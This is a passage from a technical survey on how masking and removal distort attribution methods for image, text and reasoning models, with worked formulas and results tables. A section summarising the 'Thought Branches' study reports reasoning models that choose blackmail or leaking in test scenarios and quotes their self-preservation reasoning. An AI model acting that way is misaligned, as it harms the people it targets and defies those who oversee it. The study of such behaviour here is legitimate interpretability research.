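The size of the error depends on the model's training as well as its architecture. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 lost far less accuracy under masking if its training images had included grey patches, as they do in some modern training recipes, although it still used the mask's outline to recognise some objects, such as sunglasses. Results for a ResNet-50 trained without such patches may therefore overstate the problem for one trained with them.

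### A measure of missingness bias

Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias with the KL divergence, but apply it to a model's predictions instead of its inputs. They compare each class's share of the predictions on masked inputs with its share on clean ones:

$$\text{Bias} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{masked}} \,\|\, P_{\text{clean}}) = \sum_c p^{\text{masked}}_c \ln \frac{p^{\text{masked}}_c}{p^{\text{clean}}_c}$$

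Suppose a classifier labels 100 clean photographs as 50 cats and 50 dogs, but labels the masked copies as 80 cats and 20 dogs. The bias is then

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193$$

It would be 0 if the split stayed even and 0.693 if every masked photograph became a cat.

Sridhar and colleagues credit this measure to earlier work, including the study by Jain and colleagues, although that study reported entropy instead. If the clean predictions are spread evenly over $K$ classes, the divergence equals $\ln K - H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the masked predictions. In the example, $\ln 2$ is 0.693 and $H$ is 0.500, so the divergence is again 0.193.

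The measure can miss serious damage because it compares only totals. If masking changed 25 predictions from cat to dog and 25 from dog to cat, half of the answers would change but the bias would be zero. The measure also leaves out confidence, even though Decker and colleagues found that models' probabilities become unreliable under the perturbations that explanation tools use. A useful report would include the share of changed predictions and a check on the probabilities.

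The measure can also penalise a sensible model. Suppose 60% of the photographs show cats, 40% show dogs, and a mask hides everything. The best guess for each photograph is "cat", but a model that always makes this guess has a bias of $\ln(1/0.6)$, or 0.51. When a mask hides most of the input, a high bias does not necessarily mean the fill misled the model.

### What happens to LIME's explanations

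LIME is especially prone to this bias because it hides many parts of a picture at once. Jain and colleagues ran it with 1,000 masked copies of each photograph and fitted its linear formula to the logit of the class originally predicted. If the logit for "dog" falls mainly because masking makes the picture look like a crossword, the formula divides that fall among whichever patches were hidden.

They ran LIME with eight fill colours to test how much the fill affected the result: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the highest-scoring patches by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of 20 patches that share ten have a similarity of 10/30, or 0.33. Two random lists of 20 from 196 patches share about two, for a similarity of roughly 0.05.

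For ResNet-50, the lists agreed little more than random lists would. Changing the colour changed most of the diagnosis, even though the model and the photograph were the same. The test was harsh, since few people would choose magenta as a neutral fill. For ViT-S with token dropping, the lists agreed perfectly, but only because no colour was involved, so the agreement does not show that the explanations were right.

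Balasubramanian and Feizi compared LIME's scores with the true outline of the object in 512 photographs, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation. With square patches, the similarity for ResNet-50 was 0.020 with black fill, 0.078 with grey fill and 0.250 with layer masking. A network may legitimately use the background, so a low similarity doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. But the network was the same in all three cases, so the differences must come from how the researchers hid the patches.

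For example, a model predicted "Bernese mountain dog" for a photograph of a cat and a dog. When LIME explained this prediction using black or grey fill for the masked regions, it gave high positive scores to parts of the cat and negative scores to parts of the dog. With layer masking, the scores fitted the animals much better.

### The deletion test

A common way to check an attribution is a deletion test, which removes the features with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls or how often the prediction changes. If the attribution is good, removing a few of these features should be enough to change the prediction. Jain and colleagues used this test to compare four sets of scores for each model:

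- LIME's scores for the model itself.
- LIME's scores for a second model with the same architecture but different random starting parameters.
- LIME's scores for the other architecture.
- Random scores.

For ResNet-50, all four sets of scores changed predictions at about the same rate, so removing random patches was about as effective as removing those that LIME had identified as important. For ViT-S, its own scores changed the most predictions, followed by its twin's, while ResNet-50's scores and the random ones changed few.

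The ResNet-50 result could mean that LIME's scores were useless, or that they were good but the test couldn't show it because any set of black patches changed the prediction. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it used the same kind of mask as LIME. Either way, someone debugging the network would have no evidence that LIME's explanation was better than chance.

A method by Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi has the same problem as LIME. It searches for the smallest mask that lowers the predicted class's score. When Jain and colleagues tried it on ResNet-50, its results were also no better than random in the deletion test.

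### Retraining with missing patches

If missingness bias arises because the training data contain no masked pictures, adding some should reduce it. Jain and colleagues retrained both models with a random half of the patches removed from the training pictures, an idea from ROAR, an earlier method for testing attributions. ResNet-50 then kept its predictions for much longer as patches were removed. In the deletion test, its own LIME scores now outperformed the other three sets.

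The convolutional architecture therefore does not make missingness bias inevitable, although explanations of the retrained network may not apply to the original.

ViT-S behaved almost the same before and after retraining. This is the study's best evidence for token dropping, because it suggests that the original model already handled missing tokens about as well as one trained to handle them. But token dropping accounts for only part of ViT-S's advantage over ResNet-50. When the researchers painted the patches black for ViT-S too, it showed more bias than with dropped tokens but still much less than ResNet-50.

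### Confident answers from a few pixels

Masking can also produce the opposite result, in which a model keeps its answer with almost nothing left to see. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, call this overinterpretation: a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in a part of the picture that contains nothing meaningful to a person. (The Jain among these authors is a different researcher.)

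They looked for a sufficient input subset, which is a minimal set of pixels $S$ that keeps the model's confidence in its predicted class $c$ above a chosen threshold $\tau$:

$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$$

where $x_S$ is the picture with every other pixel set to the average value. To find such a set, they tried hiding each remaining pixel, removed the one whose loss reduced confidence least, and repeated the process. The pixels that survived longest formed the subset. For the much larger ImageNet pictures, they used the model's gradients to choose pixels and removed them in batches.

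On CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 1,024 pixels, models could reach 99% confidence from less than 5% of the pixels on average. On ImageNet, Inception v3 could reach 90% confidence from about 9% of the picture. Many of these pixels lay near the borders. In a picture of a pizza, they followed the edge of the plate and the table behind it, and in one of a traffic light, they were in the sky. Four people labeling CIFAR-10 pictures reduced to 5% of their pixels got 19% right on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

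To find out whether the remaining pixels held real information, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on pictures reduced in this way. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 95.2% |
| Complete | 5% of pixels, selected by the method | 94.8% |
| Complete | 5% of pixels, chosen at random | 10.1% |
| 5%, selected by the method | 5%, selected by the method | 95.0% |
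| 5%, chosen at random | 5%, chosen at random | 51.3% |

They concluded that overinterpretation is a real fault because a network trained only on the selected pixels classified new pictures, reduced the same way, almost as well as one trained on complete pictures. The result also held when one type of network selected the pixels and another learned from them. In their view, the benchmark contains patterns that are meaningless to people but reliable within the data set, and networks learn to use them.

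The retraining result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the original network also selected the pixels in the test pictures, keeping those that supported its own prediction. The positions of these pixels alone may reveal the class, as the masks did in Rong and colleagues' experiment.

Other results also point to an effect of the mask. The network trained on complete pictures did no better than guessing on the random pixels, although a network trained on such pixels reached 51%. The random pixels therefore contained useful information, but the first network could not use it in that form, much as ResNet-50 could not use the visible parts of a photograph among black squares. The selected pixels were also specific to one network. A ResNet-18 classified its own selection with 94.8% accuracy, but another ResNet-18, trained in the same way from a different start, reached 25.8% on the same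 pixels. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that networks can learn many different patterns from the same data. The drop in accuracy would also be expected if the search had found combinations of pixels and fill that happen to trigger one network.

The mask is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Pictures that a network misclassified had smaller sufficient subsets than those it classified correctly, even though it was less confident in its wrong answers. This links the result to mistakes on complete, unmasked pictures. Training and testing with a random fifth of the pixels removed also made the subsets larger. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures from 75.1% to 80.4%, but lowered its accuracy on clean ones by one percentage point.

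Overinterpretation is thus probably partly a real fault and partly a mask artefact, and the experiments do not show how much each contributes. A subset of pixels that is sufficient for an answer is not necessarily the reason for it, since a network might use the whole pizza when it is visible. The pixels left after masking are best treated as a lead to check on complete pictures, for example by photographing pizzas on square plates.

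### Tests since 2025

More recent work mostly supports the contrast between convolutional networks and vision transformers. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows several masked images that ResNet-50 assigned to plausible but wrong classes, while vision transformers with dropped tokens classified them correctly. These examples were selected, so they don't show how common the effect is.

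In a larger test, *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) ranked image patches by how closely their internal features matched the model's classification token, then masked the highest-ranked ones. A ViT-B/16, a larger relative of ViT-S, lost no accuracy with up to 70% of the patches masked, and in some cases gained about 1.2%. The highest-ranked patches were mostly background. The model therefore stayed accurate when background was missing, as ViT-S had, but its internal scores would have been a poor guide to which parts of the picture its accuracy depended on.

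This robustness can make debugging difficult in a different way. Masking scattered patches can overwhelm a convolutional network's prediction, but it may leave a transformer enough of every object that no single patch seems to matter. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) measures the importance of each patch by keeping only about 10% of the tokens in each of 1,000 random draws. It keeps square blocks of neighbouring tokens because scattered ones usually change the prediction too little to be informative.

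*SpurLens* (2025) extends token dropping to three models that combine images with text, including Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL merges each block of four neighbouring patches into one token, so the smallest region *SpurLens* can drop in that model is 28 by 28 pixels. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) instead blocks attention to the hidden tokens in Qwen3-VL-4B, on the grounds that black pixels still carry information.

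In the most direct challenge, Sridhar and colleagues gave vision transformers trained on medical images an attention mask modelled on Jain and colleagues' method. Using this mask instead of black patches reduced the average bias only from 0.170 to 0.150 on chest X-rays and from 0.187 to 0.154 on breast tissue images. On brain scans, where hiding irrelevant areas could change a correct prediction of "tumor" to "healthy", the bias rose from 0.118 to 0.140. For comparison, a two-class model whose predictions shifted from an even split to 74% and 26% would have a bias of about 0.12.

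The measure's tendency to penalise sensible guesses does not explain this result, because the same measure put the bias on brain scans below 0.001 after retraining on masked images. The two studies differ in their images, classes, model sizes and measures, and neither shows which difference matters. Token dropping worked well for a model trained on ImageNet photographs, but it may not work as well for a transformer trained on other images.

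## Does the same problem arise with language models?

The same problem arises with language models, but removing text in an unfamiliar way can either overstate or understate the effect of losing it. A text classifier loses more accuracy than the missing words account for, much as a convolutional network does when scattered black squares cover parts of an image. When a model writes out its reasoning, an unfamiliar edit to that reasoning can have too small an effect, because the model ignores the edit or writes the missing idea again.

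### Text classifiers

The early evidence comes from classifiers. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Shi Feng, Eric Wallace and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word from an input. Models often stayed confident in their original answers even when the few remaining words made no sense to a person. As with the image networks that stayed confident on sparse pixels, this could be a real fault in the models or an effect of the unfamiliar input.

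Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, tested how much depends on the way a debugger removes a word. They compared five methods:

- Attention mask: the token stays in the sequence, but the other tokens can't draw on it, with much the same effect as token dropping in a vision transformer.
- Mask token: a special token that means "hidden word" takes the token's place.
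- Deletion: the token disappears and the text gets shorter, so later words move forward.
- Zero vector: zeros replace the numbers that represent the token inside the network.
- Averaging: a second language model proposes ten plausible fillings for the gaps, and the result is the classifier's average output over them.

The classifiers were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which first learned by guessing hidden words in ordinary text. Hase and colleagues trained them on two tasks. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SST-2, it decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. They trained each model ten times from different random seeds, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. Every method removed the same proportion of tokens, so differences in accuracy between methods should mostly reflect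 how they hid the tokens.

The attention mask and the mask token did best. The table gives the largest lead that the better of these two had over the third-best method:

| Model | Task | Lead in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI | 1.61 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI | 5.48 |
| BERT | SST-2 | 2.42 |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 4.72 |

The worst methods were much further behind. For BERT on SST-2, the zero vector was up to 10.45 points less accurate than the mask token. Averaging was regularly more than ten points less accurate than the best method. This is surprising because averaging is the only one of the five methods that gives the classifier complete sentences.

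However, the comparison was not quite even. Hase and colleagues drew ten random masks for each text and took a majority vote for the other four methods, but used only one mask for averaging because it was over ten times slower. Ten masks together reveal more of a text than one, which could explain part of the difference in results. Deletion also loses information about where text was removed, which the other methods keep. The mask token's success is less surprising, because BERT and RoBERTa had seen it many times before they learned either task.

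### Making the gaps familiar

Hase and colleagues then added masked texts to the training data, which they call counterfactual training. They double each training batch by adding a copy of every text that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens.

For BERT on SNLI, this raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. It also removed almost all of the difference between the methods. The largest remaining gap reported was 2.23 points, between the attention mask and the zero vector with 80% of the tokens missing. The ordinary models had therefore been failing to use information that was still in the text. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six data sets. The change ranged from a loss of about 1.5 points on Evidence Inference, a set of questions about clinical trials, to a tiny gain on the fact-checking set FEVER.

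Counterfactual training also changed how explanations scored on two common tests. Sufficiency keeps only the words that an explanation selects and measures how much confidence the model loses. A good explanation should lose little. Comprehensiveness is a deletion test, so a good explanation should lose a lot. In symbols, both are

$$f(x)_{\hat y} - f(\tilde x)_{\hat y}$$

where $\hat y$ is the class that the model predicts for the complete text $x$, and $\tilde x$ is the text after masking.

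These results are for random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best one it finds within 1,000 runs of the model. The numbers are percentage points of confidence lost, so a negative number means the model became more confident.

| Data set | Only selected words kept: ordinary model | Same, after counterfactual training | Selected words removed: ordinary model | Same, after counterfactual training |
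|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| SST-2 | −0.9 | 2.7 | 56.1 | 49.0 |
| BoolQ | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| FEVER | −1.5 | −1.2 | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| MultiRC | −7.4 | −6.0 | 35.3 | 22.2 |
| Evidence Inference | −17.1 | −12.7 | 42.8 | 26.5 |

The SNLI row bears directly on the finding by Feng and colleagues. The ordinary model was slightly *more* confident with at least half the words removed than with the whole text. After counterfactual training, it lost 15 points of confidence on the best fragments the search could find. This suggests that much of the original confidence arose because the fragments were unlike the training data.

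The last four rows don't show the same change, but those tasks are also different. Each includes a question or claim that Hase and colleagues never hid, and the documents are long enough that even a tenth of one can contain the relevant sentence. A model may therefore stay confident on these tasks because it still has enough information.

On all six data sets, removing the selected words lowered the model's confidence less after counterfactual training. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the drop in confidence shrank by 24 points. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to find words whose removal drives confidence toward 0 or 1 when the resulting text is unfamiliar to the model. Although scores on this removal test got worse, integrated gradients did better on sufficiency after counterfactual training on all five data sets where Hase and colleagues report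 it.

As with the retrained image networks, explanations of the new model may not apply to the original. Hase and colleagues still prefer the new model, because people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data rather than its random seed.

### Cutting text out of a prompt

Generative language models, such as those behind chatbots, learn from text of many lengths and kinds. If a debugger deletes a whole sentence from a prompt, the rest is often ordinary text that a user could have written. Replacing the sentence with a row of placeholders is much less likely to produce such text.

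However, a deletion can leave a natural sentence without being neutral. Deleting "not" from "The payment did not arrive" leaves a grammatical sentence that makes the opposite claim. The change in the model's output then measures the effect of reversing the claim, rather than the effect of leaving open whether the payment arrived.

Prompts that contain table data raise a similar difficulty. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for explaining language models that read table rows as text, gives the example of "Age: 50". Hiding only the "5" can leave "Age: 0", an invalid value that may cause errors unrelated to the importance of age. *TabSHAP* therefore removes each column's name and value together, without substituting an average or a placeholder. The instructions stay the same, so the prompt remains valid, but it may still be unusual, since a record with only two of its fifteen fields is rare in most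 data.

Someone with access to the model's internals can block attention instead. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* does this and uses the masked runs to train a second network, Seq2SHAP, which predicts Shapley values for new inputs without repeating the masking. The attention mask did well in the tests on BERT and RoBERTa. But if it distorts a newer model's outputs, Seq2SHAP will learn the distortion too.

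### Is a mask token neutral?

Papers from 2026 disagree about whether a mask token can stand for missing text in a generative model. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, write that a mask token removes a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts". Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, make the same claim for GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA, which were all trained to predict the next token. The two papers share most of their authors. Both give the claim as a reason for choosing a mask token over zeros or averages, but neither measured it.

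Their results depend heavily on it. Both papers break a model's output into interactions, which are the effects that words have only in combination. Their example is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. The basic formula for two words is

$$I_{\{\text{green},\,\text{hand}\}} = v(\{\text{green},\text{hand}\}) - v(\{\text{green}\}) - v(\{\text{hand}\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

Here $v$ measures how strongly the model favours the correct continuation when only the listed words are visible and mask tokens replace the other words under study. Three of the four terms come from prompts in which a mask token replaces "green", "hand" or both. Wang and colleagues study 13 words per prompt, which gives 8,192 combinations of visible and masked words, only one of which has no mask token.

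Both papers prove that the interactions add up exactly to the model's output on every masked prompt. This is true of any function of the masks, even one that returns random numbers, so the proof cannot show that the outputs on masked prompts are sensible.

Qin and colleagues made small formatting changes to the prompt, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS", and compared the interactions before and after. Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions changed sign or changed greatly in size. For a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06.

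Qin and colleagues interpret this as hidden instability in the model's reasoning, but it could also be instability in how the model reacts to mask tokens, which no user would ever see. The second explanation becomes more likely as the group of words grows, because the calculation combines more outputs and small erratic changes in each can build up. In the basic formula, an interaction among four words adds and subtracts 16 outputs. Qin and colleagues did find that interactions among many words were the least stable.

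Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, take the opposite view. They argue that a model trained to predict the next token never learned a state that means "absent". The standard training objective supports them:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

This objective trains the model to assign high probability to each token $x^i$ given the tokens before it, $x^{<i}$. In ordinary text those earlier tokens are all real, so training doesn't determine how the model responds to a mask token, just as it doesn't for masked images. Their own model, Steerling-8B, was instead trained to fill in masked text, so masked positions were a normal part of its training.

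The second view is better supported for ordinary next-token models. The good results for the mask token in the classifier experiments do not carry over to GPT-2 or LLaMA, which, unlike BERT and RoBERTa, were not trained on that token. The interactions could still be correct, since a model may happen to treat an unfamiliar token as uninformative, but someone has to check that for each model.

### Two other reference points

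Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, use the end-of-sequence token as their fill. A language model normally meets this token where a text stops. *DeltaTrace* asks how much each word in a prompt contributed to a response that the model has already written. It starts from two runs, one with the original prompt $x_1$ and one with a reference $x_0$, in which end-of-sequence tokens replace all the words under study. Both runs score the same stored response $y$:

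$$\Delta F = \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x_1, y_{<t}) - \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x_0, y_{<t})$$

For each operation inside the model, *DeltaTrace* divides the change in output between the two runs by the change in input. It then chains these slopes from the response back to the prompt, which gives each word in the prompt a score. The scores add up exactly to $\Delta F$. Words that supported the response have positive scores, and words that opposed it have negative ones.

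The scores describe the difference between the prompt and a passage full of end-of-sequence tokens. As with integrated gradients, a different reference passage would give different scores.

Liang and colleagues tested *DeltaTrace* on Qwen3-8B in two ways. The first was a deletion test that replaced the highest-ranked words with end-of-sequence tokens, and *DeltaTrace* had the best results on 10 of 13 tasks. This test uses the same fill as the method, so it can't show whether the fill is misleading. The second test is more informative because it uses no fill. It checks whether the highest-ranked words include the evidence needed for the answer. On four tasks that involve following the values of variables through a text, *DeltaTrace* found an average of 87.75% of the relevant words, compared with 76.57% for FlashTrace, an earlier method. On the hardest retrieval task, with eight items to look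 up, *DeltaTrace* found only 13.59%, though FlashTrace found even less.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid a placeholder altogether. They compare the probability of the response given the full prompt with its probability when one token could have been anything:

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{w} P(r \mid p_{\mu \to w})\,B(w)}$$

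Here $r$ is the response, $p$ is the prompt, and $p_{\mu \to w}$ is the prompt with token $w$ in position $\mu$. The sum runs over the model's whole vocabulary. The weight $B(w)$ is the probability of $w$ in that position given the rest of the prompt. A next-token model does not provide this directly, because it predicts each token only from the tokens before it. Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to obtain it. They multiply the probability of $w$ given the earlier tokens by the probability of the later tokens given the earlier tokens and $w$, then rescale the products to add up to 1.

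Suppose the response has a probability of 0.6 with the original token and 0.1 with the only plausible alternative. If the context makes the original token 20% likely, the denominator is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, and the score is $\ln 3$, or 1.10. If the context makes it 90% likely, the denominator is 0.55 and the score is only 0.09. The response depends on the token equally in both cases, but the token gets almost no credit when the rest of the prompt makes it predictable.

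In one test, the method found a formatting problem in a prompt that began with "Passage" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. The small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a muddled answer. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, which means that other tokens would have made this answer more likely. The model gave a higher probability to "entence", as in "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the model answered clearly. It gave the same answer when they changed only the second half of the word, but this produced "Passentence", which shows that tokens with a high probability under the model do not always make text that a person would write.

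The evidence so far comes from only seven prompts and eight models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it runs the model once for every token in the vocabulary at each position in the prompt. And because it changes one token at a time, it can miss information that the prompt repeats elsewhere.

### Editing a model's reasoning

*DeltaTrace* and probabilistic attribution both hold the model's response fixed while changing the prompt. This creates another problem with models that reason in writing before they answer. If the reasoning restates a fact from the prompt, removing the fact from the prompt still leaves it in the model's context.

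In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show how much influence can survive in this way. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. They selected 40 questions for which the hint made the wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely, and for each they picked a piece of reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. Then they deleted the hint, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual from sentence to sentence. Someone who deleted the hint but kept the reasoning would therefore badly underestimate the hint's effect.

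A language model's reasoning can also be debugged. One way is to delete or rewrite a sentence and see whether the answer changes, but the model might never have written the hand-edited sentence at that point. Resampling instead has the model write its own continuation many times from the start of the sentence.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling on mathematics problems. They chose ten hard problems that DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence up to the point where the answer was settled, the model wrote 100 continuations from just before it. The importance of a sentence $S_i$ is

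$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr]$$

where $A$ is the final answer when the sentence is present, $A'$ is the final answer after resampling, and $T_i$ is the new sentence in its place. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only continuations in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the old one. If the model is right 80% of the time with the sentence and 50% of the time with a different one, the importance is 0.22.

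By this measure, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt, such as a decision to go back and check. An older method interrupts the reasoning after each sentence and adds text that forces an immediate answer. With the older method, calculations ranked highest. The results differ mainly because a plan often has no effect on an immediate answer, since the calculations that depend on it haven't happened yet. The forced ending is also an unnatural interruption, but that is not the main reason for the difference.

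Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. They recognised that this might push the model out of distribution, so they compared the results with those from resampling. The two were positively correlated in 19 of 20 solutions, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. The correlation supports using attention blocking as a rough guide, but it is low enough that the method could easily be wrong about any particular sentence.

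### Edited against resampled sentences

*Thought Branches* directly compares edited and resampled reasoning. In its test scenarios, models could blackmail someone or leak private information as whistleblowers. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting another option. The sentences came from four sources: the researchers, another model's reasoning, the same model's reasoning in a different run, and resampling. For resampling, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

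The first three kinds of insertion had little effect on how often the model went on to blackmail or leak. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour altogether. The researchers also looked at the text immediately around each insertion:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
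|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence without changing its plan. The models ignored resampled sentences about half as often as inserted ones, or less, but for blackmail the two kinds of sentence changed plans at similar rates. Inserted sentences seem to have changed the plan briefly before the model returned to it. Macar and colleagues report that such edits often looked out of place and that the models ignored or soon overrode them.

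The third row is the most informative about distribution because its sentences were the model's own words but came from a different context. The problem was therefore the combination of sentence and context, as when a row of tabular data describes a retired nine-year-old.

Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference. Resampled sentences may also be more persuasive because they can refer to the people and plans in the scenario, unlike a general remark about ethics. Either way, a handwritten edit that changes nothing is poor evidence that the idea it expresses doesn't matter.

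Deleting a sentence has a related problem, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea no longer reappeared, and called the number of attempts the sentence's resilience. They tested four reasoning models, with 20 examples of blackmail from each and 100 continuations per sentence. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts. Even when the idea was absent from the rest of the reasoning, the final decision hardly changed (an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect on the decision.

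Simple resampling had missed this contrast and made all types of sentence look about equally important. However, the result covers only what the models wrote, so something like self-preservation could still have affected the decision without appearing in the text.

Resampling takes a lot of compute, since a solution of 144 sentences can require more than 14,000 continuations at 100 per sentence. It also removes only ideas that the model can plausibly do without. If every continuation returns to the same idea, there are no natural examples without it to use for comparison.

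### Removing internal activations

The same problem arises when researchers debug models by removing or replacing activations, the numbers that a network passes from one layer to the next. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, studied activation patching, which overwrites part of the activations for one input with values from another. Suppose that a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius $r$. A patch that combines the horizontal position of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical position of its topmost point produces a point $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the disc, even though each coordinate is normal by itself. Grant and colleagues found such shifts in practice with three common techniques. A shift is harmless to the final output if the later layers do not respond to it. It can mislead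 if it activates a pathway that the model does not use on real inputs, because the output may then seem to confirm a false theory of how the model works. Grant and colleagues reduced the shifts in a language model with seven billion parameters by adding a penalty for unnatural activations to a method that learns which directions to patch. The patches had the intended effect on the model's behaviour as often as they did without the penalty.

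## Is the model's answer to an unnatural input an error or a fact about the model?

A model's output on an unnatural input is always a fact about that model. It becomes an error when someone reads it as evidence of something else, such as what the model learned from its training data or how it treats real cases. Researchers disagree about which of these an attribution should describe. The debate has centred on whether Shapley values should use the marginal or the conditional value function.

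The dispute is still open. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional values as the standard and leaves marginal ones aside. Sarpong and Commey point out that Kernel SHAP uses the marginal version by default. They think that the value function is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based attribution, and that asking which of two methods is correct usually means asking which properties one prefers.

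### Marginal and conditional values

The marginal function draws the hidden values from every row of the data, while the conditional function uses only rows that match the kept values. In the alarm system's data, the two sensors always agree. Suppose both sensors now read 1 and each reading occurs in half the rows. All four models output 0.5 on average when both readings are hidden, and 1 when both are kept. The two functions differ only when a coalition keeps one sensor and hides the other.

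Take the model that uses sensor A alone, and a coalition that keeps only B. The marginal function draws A's reading from all cases, so half of the outputs are 0 and the value is 0.5. The conditional function uses only cases in which B reads 1. A reads 1 in all of them, so the value is 1. If the coalition keeps only A, both functions give 1. The marginal Shapley values are therefore

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0$$

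The conditional ones are $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.25$ for each sensor. The same calculation for the other models gives:

| Model | Marginal value, only A kept | Marginal value, only B kept | Marginal Shapley values (A, B) | Conditional Shapley values (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| A or B | 1 | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
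| A alone | 1 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| B alone | 0.5 | 1 | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Unlike the conditional Shapley values, the marginal ones show when a model ignores a sensor. However, they are the same for "A and B" and "A or B", even though these models give opposite outputs when exactly one sensor reads 0. A coalition's marginal value rises only when the second sensor joins for "A and B", and only when the first joins for "A or B". Each sensor joins first in half of the orders, so averaging over the orders gives both models the same Shapley values. The difference is still visible in the two columns of values with one sensor kept.

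A small change in the sampling would give all four models different attributions again. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that a debugger can draw all the hidden values from the same row or draw each column separately. For "A and B" with both sensors hidden, the average output is 0.5 if the two readings come from the same row, but only 0.25 if they come from separate rows. With separate draws, the Shapley values become (0.375, 0.375) for "A and B" and (0.125, 0.125) for "A or B". The four models' attributions differ only because the calculation relies even more on inputs that never occur.

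### The case for recording what the model does

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the marginal function is the right definition, although Lundberg and Lee used it only as an approximation to the conditional one. It also argues that approximating the conditional function more closely makes SHAP worse.

Their argument rests on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Someone who observes that sensor A reads 1 can infer that B reads 1 as well. Someone who types a 1 into A's input field changes nothing about B. Causal inference writes the second case with Judea Pearl's "do" operator:

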